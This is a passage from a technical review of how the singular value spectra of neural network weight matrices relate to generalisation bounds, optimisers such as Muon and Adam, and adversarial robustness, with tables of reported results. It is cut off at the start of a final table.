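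These figures leave out constants, depth and logarithms. With the same omissions, the closest earlier measure, Bartlett's, was about 10¹⁵, far more than the parameter count. The new bound is still vacuous, because the seven layers listed have 4.2 million effective parameters in total, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. It also covers only the compressed network, though Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues later extended it to the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization* (2021).

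### Stable rank normalisation

Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, took the bounds as a recipe for training. They concede that such bounds typically have minimal practical utility, but asked whether controlling both of the main factors would help in practice. Their method applies these steps to each layer during training, for a target stable rank r:

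1. Estimate the top singular value and its directions by power iteration, and divide the matrix by σ1.
2. Subtract the top piece, u1v1ᵀ.
3. If the remainder's Frobenius norm is above √(r − 1), shrink the remainder to that size.
4. Add the top piece back. If step 3 shrank the remainder, the stable rank is now exactly r.

With a target of 30, one of the flat layer's singular values stays at 1 and the other 99 shrink to 0.54. Sanyal and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change, in Frobenius norm, that reaches the target without altering the top singular value. The method takes no more computation than spectral normalisation, which consists of step 1 alone.

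They trained five kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-100, with stable rank targets of 30% and 50% of each layer's maximum rank. Stable rank normalisation gave the best test accuracy on all of them except AlexNet, where it nearly tied with spectral normalisation. On ResNet-110, its accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 71.5% for spectral normalisation and 72.4% for ordinary training. The normalised networks also memorised fewer random labels.

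A target that is too low can leave a network unable to do its task. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments with image generators, the network trained to tell real images from generated ones could not do so when normalised with a target of 10%.

Both kinds of normalisation set every spectral norm to 1, so they give the same product bound. The gain in accuracy over spectral normalisation must therefore come from the rest of the spectrum. But the normalisation also changes training in other ways, so the generalisation bound may not explain the gain.

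### Tests of the bounds

In 2019, two groups tested whether such measures follow the actual generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, combined three values of each of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate. They trained each network to the same loss, then ranked the networks by each measure and by generalisation gap. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher measure always goes with a larger gap and −1 if it always goes with a smaller one.

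| Measure | All networks | Average when one setting varies |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Full spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Sum of stable ranks | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |

For all seven settings, the spectral bound moved in the opposite direction to the generalisation gap. More dropout, for example, usually narrows the gap, but the networks trained with more dropout had larger norms. Sharpness, which predicted the gap best, measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error.

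The sum of stable ranks did better than the bound that contains it. Its correlation was positive for five settings, including learning rate (0.74) and weight decay (0.67), but −0.90 for depth. The sum has more terms for deeper networks, which had smaller gaps in this experiment. In a second test, which measured how well each quantity predicts which of two networks has the smaller gap, the sum scored little better than a random number.

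Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, varied the number of training examples, N, instead. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to N^(−0.43), but the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to N, and both 2017 bounds grew at least as fast as N^0.68. With ten times the data, test error fell by almost two thirds while the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds behaved better with larger training batches.

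Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique of bounding the gap for all networks in a class at once. They constructed cases in which every classifier that training produces has a test error of at most ε, but any uniform convergence bound on the gap is at least about 1 − ε, even if it covers only those classifiers.

Later tests also found problems with other measures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction in at least one experimental setting. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) found that switching the optimiser or changing its learning rate tenfold could reverse the trend of the path norm, a measure built from products of weights along paths through the network, while barely changing the test error.

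### Recent bounds

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, replace the stable rank with the sum of (σᵢ/σ1)^p over a layer's singular values. This sum is the stable rank at p = 2 and approaches the ordinary rank as p approaches 0. One may choose p for each layer after training. If P is B times the product of spectral norms, a layer with n inputs and n′ outputs contributes

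P^(2p/(p+2)) · [Σ(σᵢ/σ1)^p]^(2/(p+2)) · (n + n′)^(1 + p/(p+2)).

A larger p makes the bound benefit more from concentration but also depend more on the product of norms, P. For the spiked layer, increasing P from 1 to 10 raises the contribution at p = 2 from about 4,000 to about 40,000, while the contribution at p = 0 stays at about 20,000. At P = 10, counting all 100 directions therefore gives a better bound than using the concentration.

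Ledent and colleagues describe earlier norm-based bounds as vacuous by large margins. Their own theorems omit constants and logarithms, so they do not by themselves show that a bound is below 1. For weight matrices of exactly low rank, the number of examples needed grows as width × rank × depth². With width 1,000, rank 100 and depth 5, this product is 2.5 million before constants and logarithms are included. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) builds on the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, which contains a product of squared spectral norms.

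Non-vacuous bounds come from other methods, such as optimising the bound directly or compressing the network heavily. Zhang and Louis favour a bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training set. It does not use the trained network's singular values. They also cite *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) for the result that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with far more parameters than data.

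### What average test error says about one input

Even a tight generalisation bound would not certify robustness. Suppose the first entry of every input is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and a classifier uses only the sign of this entry. It makes no errors on test data, but an attacker can change its answer on any input with a perturbation slightly larger than 0.1. More training examples would lower a bound on the test error without moving any input further from the decision boundary.

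An example with margin γ has a certified radius of γ/(√2 P), where P is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and the complexity term in the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues contains P/γ. Their bound can therefore be below 1 only if the certified radius is large. For three spiked layers and 60,000 training examples, the radius would have to exceed half the length of the longest input, even with the constant in the bound set to 1. A network that met this condition would already have an excellent certificate from its margins and spectral norms.

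## Measurements of spectra in trained networks

The usefulness of the theorems above depends on the spectra that training produces. Judging a measured spectrum requires a baseline, because training starts from random weights and the spectrum of a random matrix is not flat.

### The random baseline

Suppose the entries of an m × n matrix (with m ≤ n) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its singular values fill the range from

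x₋ = s√n · (1 − √(m/n)) to x₊ = s√n · (1 + √(m/n)),

with a density proportional to √((x₊² − x²)(x² − x₋²)) / x. This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, use it as a baseline for the weights of language models.

For a square matrix, x₋ is zero and the density has the shape of a quarter circle. Small values are common, and values near the upper edge of 2s√n are rare. The Frobenius norm is about sn and the spectral norm about 2s√n, so the stable rank is about s²n² / (4s²n) = n/4. Integrating over the quarter circle gives the other measures. For a 1000 × 1000 random matrix, they are approximately:

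| Measure | Random matrix | Flat matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 250 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear-to-spectral ratio | 424 | 1,000 |
| Participation ratio | 500 | 1,000 |
| Exponential of the σ² entropy | 607 | 1,000 |
| Effective rank | 805 | 1,000 |

A stable rank of a quarter of the maximum is therefore not evidence of learning. The spiked layer's stable rank is 2.04, far below the value of about 25 for a random 100 × 100 matrix, but its effective rank is 88.7, above the random matrix's value of about 80.

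Stable rank also depends on the shape of the matrix. For a random m × n matrix it is about m/(1 + √(m/n))², which is 444 for a 1000 × 4000 matrix. A difference between the raw stable ranks of a square layer and a wide one may therefore have existed before training.

### Finding values outside the random bulk

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, model a trained weight matrix as a learned signal plus random noise. Suppose the noise is a large square matrix whose singular values have an upper edge at 2, and the signal is a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ. The signal then separates one singular value from the bulk only if θ is above 1, and that value is close to θ + 1/θ.

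With n = 1,000 and θ = 10, the outlier is at 10.1. It lowers the stable rank from 250 to 11 but the effective rank only from 805 to about 793.

An outlier's singular vectors also approximate the learned directions. Nishikawa and colleagues added signals of strength 3 and 2 to 100 × 200 noise matrices whose singular values have an upper edge at about 1.7. The squared cosine between the true output direction and the recovered one averaged 0.94 for the stronger signal and 0.86 for the weaker one, as the theory predicts.

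In a trained network nobody knows the noise level s, so one estimates it by fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to the observed spectrum. The threshold for outliers is then the law's upper edge, plus a small allowance because the largest singular value of a finite random matrix fluctuates. Nishikawa and colleagues counted outliers this way in a network of three fully connected layers:

| Layer | Singular values | Outliers, MNIST digits | Outliers, CIFAR-10 photos |
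|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 51 | 226 |
| 2 | 512 | 20 | 95 |
| 3 | 350 | 10 | 61 |

The harder dataset produced four to six times as many outliers. The counts depend somewhat on the fitting method. Another method gave 260 outliers instead of 226 for the first layer on CIFAR-10. In a version of AlexNet, a layer with 4,096 singular values had only 10 or 11 outliers on either dataset.

A network can depend on a weight matrix even when the matrix's spectrum looks random. Staats and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to about 50%, while the frozen network's fell from 46% to the level of random guessing, because its later layers had adapted to the random layers and depended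 on their details.

### Heavy tails and fitted exponents

In some trained networks the spectrum has no clear edge. Martin and Mahoney observed that the spectra of larger networks often have heavy tails, in which the number of singular values above a given size falls only as a power of that size. One can describe such a tail by fitting a density proportional to λ^(−α) to the squared singular values λ, where a lower α means a heavier tail. The software package WeightWatcher scores a layer's quality by a fitted exponent named Alpha.

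The power-law exponent α also measures concentration. If a whole spectrum follows the power law, the k-th largest squared singular value is proportional to k^(−1/(α−1)). With 1,000 singular values, the stable rank is then about 149 for α = 4, 62 for α = 3 and 7.5 for α = 2. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change α, so α cannot bound an output change without a norm either.

*SETOL* (2025) offers a theory of why the exponents should track quality. It models a single layer as a student learning to imitate a teacher, takes the teacher's properties from measurements, and uses random matrix theory to derive a formula for the layer's quality. The derivation relies on a high-temperature approximation from statistical physics and on assumptions that the paper tests experimentally, so it gives a possible explanation of the link but guarantees nothing about any particular network. Quality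 here means how well a layer has learned, which is different from how far an attacker can move its output.

Researchers also dispute whether the tails follow power laws. A fitting routine returns an exponent for any spectrum, so the fit needs a separate statistical test. Thamm and colleagues ran such a test and rejected the heavy-tail hypothesis for LeNet, AlexNet and a three-layer network. Nishikawa and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet's fully connected layers after training on CIFAR-10 and got the same result. These networks are small by current standards, so larger ones may still have power-law tails.

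Exponents from different papers may not be comparable because, as with the entropy measures, some papers use the singular values and others use their squares. Nishikawa and colleagues fitted the singular values. If the tail of the squared values has exponent α, the tail of the singular values has exponent 2α − 1, so an exponent of 3 for the squares corresponds to 5 for the singular values.

### Small singular values in transformers

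Staats and colleagues compared the spectra of three language models, BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with a random baseline, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Each transformer block has an attention part, with query, key, value and output matrices, and a feed-forward part, with an up-projection that widens the internal vector and a down-projection that narrows it. The query matrices had large outliers in all three models. The attention-output matrices were much closer to the random baseline.

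The feed-forward matrices of Pythia also had outliers *below* the random range. To test whether these reflected learning, Staats and colleagues compared each matrix's input directions v1, v2, ... with the principal directions along which the layer's inputs vary. The two sets matched well for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and poorly in between. In Pythia, the match at the top of the spectrum appeared within the first 1,000 training updates, and the match at the bottom appeared much later.

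They then tested what the model loses without each part of the spectrum:

1. Sort the singular values of every matrix from largest to smallest and divide them into ten equal groups.
2. Choose one type of matrix, such as the up-projections, and set one group to zero in all matrices of that type.
3. Measure how much the perplexity rises on a collection of books. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a language model predicts text.

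Removing the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity the most for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the removed singular values got smaller. But for the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum.

The shape of these matrices helps to explain this. In a large square random matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values are less than 8% of the largest, so the layer passes on little of its input along those directions even before training. In a random 1000 × 4000 matrix, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can store information in such a matrix by shrinking a direction relative to the others.

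The effect of removing small singular values also depends on whether removal comes before or after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between training runs, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. This dependence on order may explain why one earlier paper found small singular values essential in fine-tuned models, while another improved a model's performance by deleting them without further training.

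Staats and colleagues also warn that deleting small singular values could undo a model's alignment, its training to behave as intended. Their experiments did not test this, and answering yes-or-no questions is a much narrower skill than behaving as intended.

These changes barely affect the stable rank. In a random 1000 × 4000 matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values account for about 3% of the sum of squares, so deleting them lowers the stable rank by about 3%. A concentrated spectrum is therefore not enough to justify ignoring the directions with small singular values when predicting a transformer's behaviour.

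### Do singular directions carry a readable meaning?

Many of a transformer's matrices read from or write to the same internal vector, which the model finally converts into scores for the next word. Applying this conversion to a singular direction therefore shows which words the direction favours most. In GPT-2, a family of early OpenAI language models, many of the resulting word lists have a recognisable theme, such as fire or journalism, while lists from random matrices do not. Deleting a fire-themed direction from one attention head lowers the model's score for "fire" after a suitable prompt, but deleting a single direction rarely changes the model's overall behaviour because other layers do similar work.

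The top direction is often an exception, and its list may contain little more than very common words. Brown similarly reports that the top direction in the image classifier VGG-16 was systematically harder to interpret than the others. It tended to respond to something like fur or hair, which appears in many classes. The direction that sets the spectral norm may therefore be of little use for explaining how the network distinguishes classes.

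A matrix's top input direction, v1, can have a large effect inside the network. Wang et al. (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied the few tokens (words or pieces of words) whose internal vectors grow far longer than those of other tokens. They traced this growth to the v1 of a matrix that approximates the module responsible.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes interpreting a model by reading the singular directions of its weight matrices instead of training a separate network. This takes less computation, but it requires gaps between the singular values. If two singular values are equal, rotating their directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition, and if they are close, a tiny change in the weights can mix the directions. If all of a layer's singular values were equal, the choice of a "third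 direction" would be arbitrary, and so would the list of words used to interpret it.

### How Muon flattens updates

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the spectrum. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. For a matrix W with gradient G, one step works as follows:

1. Add the new gradient to a decaying total of earlier ones: M ← βM + G.
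2. Decompose this total as M = UΣVᵀ and replace every non-zero singular value with 1, which gives O = UVᵀ.
3. Update the weights: W ← W − ηO, where η is the learning rate.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, instead rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. This does not make the singular values more equal.

A full decomposition at every training step would take too long, so Muon approximates step 2 with Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication. The simplest version scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. Each round changes a singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999 in successive rounds. Muon typically uses about five rounds of a similar formula.

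If M has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far along the dominant direction as along any other, while a Muon step moves them equally far along all 100 directions.

Updates with flat spectra can still add up to weights with a concentrated spectrum, as with the sums discussed earlier. Suppose 100 Muon updates of equal size all contain the same component u1v1ᵀ, while their other 99 directions vary at random from one update to the next. When the updates are added, the shared component grows a hundredfold and the others partly cancel. The sum therefore has a stable rank of about 2, even though each update has a stable rank of 100.

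*The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) analyses an idealised form of Muon on a regression problem that many weight matrices solve exactly. (An AI system wrote nearly all of the paper, and the researchers inspected its theorem statements, proofs and experimental logs.) As this form of Muon moves among the exact solutions, each singular value shrinks at a rate between 0 and η that depends on the data. The spectrum flattens only if the large singular values shrink sufficiently faster than the small ones. If both shrink by the same amount, for example from 2 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the spectrum becomes more concentrated.

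Beneventano and colleagues also ran Muon on ten small problems of recovering a matrix from a few measurements. Its solutions had nuclear norms between 1.29 and 2.02 times the smallest possible. Their spectral entropy was on average 1.08 nats higher than that of the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, which corresponds to roughly three times as many significant directions. Muon therefore did not favour low-rank solutions here, whereas gradient descent from a small starting point tends to.

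In a still simpler example, the choice of optimiser changes a matrix's spectral norm (its worst-case stretch) but not its spectral concentration. Qu and colleagues consider a matrix W that only has to map one input x to one output y. Starting from zero, Muon converges to yxᵀ/‖x‖², the solution with the smallest spectral norm. A simplified version of Adam converges to y·sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of x. If x has one entry of 10 and 100 entries of 1, the Adam solution's spectral norm is 29% larger than Muon's. Both matrices have rank one, so their stable rank and effective rank are 1.

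### Muon and Adam compared in trained networks

Networks trained with Muon usually have flatter weight spectra. Qu and colleagues used the NanoChat code to train two language models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. They tuned the Adam model to reach a similar benchmark score. The query, key and value matrices had a notably higher stable rank in the Muon model. Two models can therefore perform about equally well even when their weight spectra differ in concentration.

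Qu and colleagues also measured the SVD entropy, which is computed from the squared singular values and ranges from 0 to 1. A random 1000 × 1000 matrix has an SVD entropy of about 0.93, so values close to 1 are normal even before training.

In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*, Stupariu and Manolache (2026) trained three networks to recognise objects from 3D point clouds and measured both the stable rank and Roy and Vetterli's effective rank. One of the networks, EGNN, is equivariant to rotation, meaning that rotating the input changes its internal features in a matching way. Both ranks were higher under Muon in every layer of EGNN and in most layers of PointNet and DGCNN. Muon also gave higher accuracy, but Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the flatter spectra caused it.

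Other results suggest that the connection is weak. Beneventano and colleagues found that in small language models, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but not under Muon, which also reached a lower loss on held-out text. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the stable rank did not collapse under either optimiser, and AdamW performed better.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* tests which matrices benefit from Muon, using a language model of 160 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices lowered the loss only to 3.89, while using it for everything except those two gave 3.59. Qu and colleagues report stable ranks averaged over query, key and value matrices, but the query and key matrices contributed little to Muon's advantage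 in this experiment.

Comparisons between finished models call for similar caution. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examines the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final internal vector into scores for the next token. Models with a higher effective rank tended to perform better, but several with a high effective rank did poorly and some with a low one did well.

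Differences in spectra between optimisers may not reflect differences in what the networks compute, because rescaling the units of a ReLU network changes its layers' spectra but not its outputs. Stable rank and entropy ignore scale, so a higher value of either under Muon does not show that the spectral norms, or their product, are lower.

The experiments of Stupariu and Manolache include a test that comes closer to robustness. They also measured accuracy on a version of the test set with corrupted point clouds:

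| Network | Optimiser | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGNN | Adam | 76.9% | 65.8% | 11.2 |
| EGNN | Muon | 82.1% | 70.1% | 12.0 |
| PointNet | Adam | 84.5% | 72.9% | 11.7 |
| PointNet | Muon | 87.2% | 75.9% | 11.3 |
| DGCNN | Adam | 87.1% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| DGCNN | Muon | 89.1% | 77.8% | 11.2 |

Networks trained with Muon were more accurate on corrupted inputs in every case, but they were also more accurate on clean ones, and the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted inputs was nearly the same for both optimisers. For EGNN, where the ranks were higher in every layer, the drop was slightly larger under Muon. The corruptions were not chosen to fool a particular network, so the results are weak evidence about worst-case changes, which have to be tested with deliberate attacks.

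## Experiments that change the spectrum and measure robustness

The comparison of optimisers on corrupted point clouds used corruptions that were not designed to fool a particular network. Other researchers have altered the spectra of a network's weight matrices and then attacked the network. For each test image, an attack algorithm searches for an adversarial perturbation, a change that makes the network misclassify the image, within a size limit called the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

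Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) ran the widest range of these experiments in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They started from the practical question of whether compressible layers are easier to attack. A layer with a few dominant singular values is easy to compress because one can delete the rest with little loss, but an attacker may be able to exploit those few dominant directions.

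### A bound based on compressibility

Take a layer with h inputs, h outputs and singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ... ≥ σh, and choose a number k of values to keep. Barsbey and colleagues describe the spectrum with two further numbers. The error ε is the fraction of the nuclear norm that the deleted values account for, so a small ε means that the layer is compressible. The spread β says how uneven the kept values are: σk = (1 − β)σ1, so β is 0 when they are all equal. The bound is

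σ1 ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖F,

and its proof takes three steps:

1. The k largest singular values add up to (1 − ε) times the nuclear norm.
2. Each of them is at least (1 − β)σ1, so their sum is at least k(1 − β)σ1. Therefore σ1 is at most (1 − ε)/(k(1 − β)) times the nuclear norm.
3. The nuclear norm is at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

For the spiked layer (one singular value of 7 and 99 of 0.718) with k = 1, β is 0 and ε is 0.91. The bound is 8.97, and the true value is 7. All the excess comes from step 3, which replaces a nuclear norm of 78.1 with 100. With k = 10 the bound rises to 16.8, which is worse than the Frobenius norm of 10.

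At a fixed Frobenius norm, a more compressible layer has a higher bound, but not necessarily a higher spectral norm. For example, a layer with ten singular values of √10 and 90 of zero also has a Frobenius norm of 10. With k = 1, its ε is 0.90, so it counts as slightly more compressible than the spiked layer. Its bound is 10, but its spectral norm is only 3.16.

Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound, σ1 ≥ √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖F. For h = 100 and k = 1, this bound gives no information unless ε is below 0.1, meaning that the largest singular value makes up more than 90% of the nuclear norm. The stable rank is more useful here because σ1 is exactly the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank.

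The bound for a whole network is the product of the layer bounds, with correction terms, similar to those in SeqLip, for the alignment of neighbouring layers. Barsbey and colleagues tested this bound on networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They varied the rank of the weight matrices and measured the robustness gap, the amount by which an attack raises the loss. The correlation between the bound and the gap was 0.947, although the bound was about ten times too large. Only the rank differed between these networks, so any quantity that changes steadily with rank would have correlated well with the gap. The layers' norms rose with compressibility, while the alignment between layers showed no consistent pattern.

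### Concentrating one layer at a fixed Frobenius norm

In the cleanest experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU units on MNIST digits. They penalized the nuclear norm of the first weight matrix and rescaled that matrix at every training step to keep its Frobenius norm constant.

Without the rescaling, the experiment would have mixed the effects of smaller weights and a less even spectrum. An optimiser can lower the nuclear norm by shrinking every weight, which makes the layer less sensitive in all directions. With the Frobenius norm fixed, it can lower the nuclear norm only by making the spectrum less even, and the layer's typical sensitivity stays the same.

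As the penalty grew, the networks kept their accuracy when more of their small singular values were deleted, but their robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant input directions and changed the hidden layer's output by a larger fraction of its length on the clean image.

Part of this outcome is arithmetic, because lowering the stable rank at a constant Frobenius norm always increases σ1, as in the earlier table of fixed norms. The experiment also shows that the output layer did not compensate for the larger stretch, and that real attacks exploit it. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, perturbations of 100 images were spread over all of the first 20 singular directions without the penalty, and clustered on a few of them with it. On one image, an attack with access to the gradients had settled on v1 by its sixth step. Another attack, with access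 only to the logits, found the vulnerable directions after about 200 steps.

### Deeper networks and transformers

The same pattern appeared when Barsbey and colleagues concentrated the spectrum by limiting the rank of each weight matrix in a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, again at a fixed Frobenius norm. It also appeared in convolutional networks trained with ordinary weight decay. The pattern held under other attacks, including one that uses random search instead of gradients.

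Many of their experiments concentrate the weights in a few neurons rather than in a few singular values. A penalty called group lasso pushes most rows (neurons) of a weight matrix towards zero and leaves a few large ones. This also concentrates the spectrum, because the k largest singular values always account for at least as much of the matrix's sum of squares as any k rows do. The table shows the effect of applying the penalty while fine-tuning two pretrained vision transformers, ViT and Swin. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

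| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss of robustness.

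Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised robust accuracy overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust. The weakness also persisted when the task changed. Barsbey and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty during the CIFAR-100 training gave lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

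Pruned networks were more accurate and more robust when training reduced the spread β by penalising the variance among the largest 5% of row norms, and the amount pruned from each layer depended on its ε. Penalising the alignment between neighbouring layers also improved robustness.

### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many different images. Barsbey and colleagues used universal perturbations to separate the effects of concentration and scale. They raised the fixed Frobenius norm without any penalty in one set of networks, and in another they kept the norm fixed and used group lasso to make the layers more compressible. Both sets became easier to fool with perturbations made for each image, but only the compressible networks also became vulnerable to universal perturbations.

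A plausible reason is that the top input direction of a weight matrix does not depend on the image. If one direction dominates, a change along it is amplified for most inputs, whereas larger weights with an even spectrum amplify all directions about equally. The reverse experiment fits this explanation, since training against universal perturbations reduced the spread β far more than ordinary adversarial training did. These results are the best evidence that concentration matters separately from the overall size of the weights.

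### Low-rank training

Low-rank training saves memory by storing a weight matrix as USVᵀ, where S is a small r × r matrix and U and V have perpendicular columns of length one. Savostianova, Zangrando and colleagues observed in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) that this can make networks easier to attack. In a small digit classifier with 80% of its parameters removed, the layers' condition numbers rose very steeply during training, while those of the full network grew moderately. They argue that the few remaining singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

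Their theory bounds the relative change in a network's output by the relative change in its input, multiplied by the condition numbers of all layers and a constant for the activations. They define the condition number as the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, so the inequality can fail for the low-rank layers it is meant to cover. For example, a matrix that keeps the first of two coordinates and deletes the second has condition number 1 under this definition. Changing the input from (0.01, 1) to (0.02, 1) is a relative change of 1%, but it doubles the output.

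The experiments do not depend on that inequality. CondLR, the method of Savostianova and colleagues, clips the singular values of S at every training step to a narrow band around their root-mean-square value, which keeps the condition number below 1 + τ. For a given rank r and Frobenius norm, this brings σ1 close to its minimum, ‖W‖F/√r. The table gives results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The attack, FGSM (fast gradient sign method), changes each pixel in a single step by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

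| Training | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 91.0% | 45.9% |
| Low rank, no control | 50% | 90.0% | 38.5% |
| Low rank, no control | 80% | 88.1% | 29.9% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 50.2% |
| CondLR, τ = 0.1 | 80% | 90.5% | 40.1% |

With half the parameters removed, CondLR was more robust than the full network. But with a perfectly flat spectrum (τ = 0) and the same compression, its robust accuracy was 42.9%, below that of the full network.

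Savostianova and colleagues also trained networks in which every non-zero singular value is 1, so the rank changes while σ1 stays fixed. (For convolutions, these are the singular values of the filters reshaped into a matrix.) Robust accuracy fell from 45.7% without compression to 40.5% with half the parameters removed and 38.6% with 80% removed. The total loss was 7 points, compared with 16 when nothing controlled the spectrum. The training algorithms differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that growing singular values cause more than half of the loss in robust accuracy at low rank. The rest may come from smaller margins.

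### Penalising an uneven spectrum

Clipping requires a rank chosen in advance. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, let the rank adapt during training and add a penalty instead:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖F, with α² = ‖S‖F²/r.

This equals √r times the standard deviation of the squared singular values. It is 0 for the flat layer and 48.2 for the spiked one. A little algebra ties it to the participation ratio, PR:

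R² = ‖S‖F⁴ · (1/PR − 1/r).

An optimiser can therefore lower the penalty either by raising the participation ratio or by shrinking the weights, and both reduce the worst-case stretch.

In one layer of VGG16, low-rank training without the penalty gave singular values from 0.82 to 2.78, a condition number of 3.4. In the ordinary network, they ranged from 0.94 to 1.86, a condition number of 2.0. The low-rank layer had both a higher condition number and a higher spectral norm, so this comparison cannot separate their effects on robustness.

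The next table gives robust accuracy at the largest budget tested, under a version of FGSM that measures changes to the input by Euclidean length. UCM is a set of aerial images. Compression removed about 95% of VGG16's parameters and between 73% and 88% of ViT's.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UCM | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
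| ViT, UCM | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

The penalty helped in all four cases. It recovered most of the loss from compression for VGG16, but only about a quarter for ViT on the aerial images. Either much of ViT's loss there came from something other than the unevenness that R measures, or the penalty was too weak to remove that unevenness.

### Muon in adversarial training

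In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the optimiser instead of adding a penalty. They compared Muon, which equalises the singular values of each update, with AdamW and SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the usual choice for adversarial training. In PreActResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average condition number of the layers stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD. With AdamW it rose to about 50 within 30 passes through the data.

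In the following table, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under attacks in all three distance measures. Clean accuracy is in brackets. The networks were trained on a mixture of two of these attack types, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

| Network and data | SGD | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
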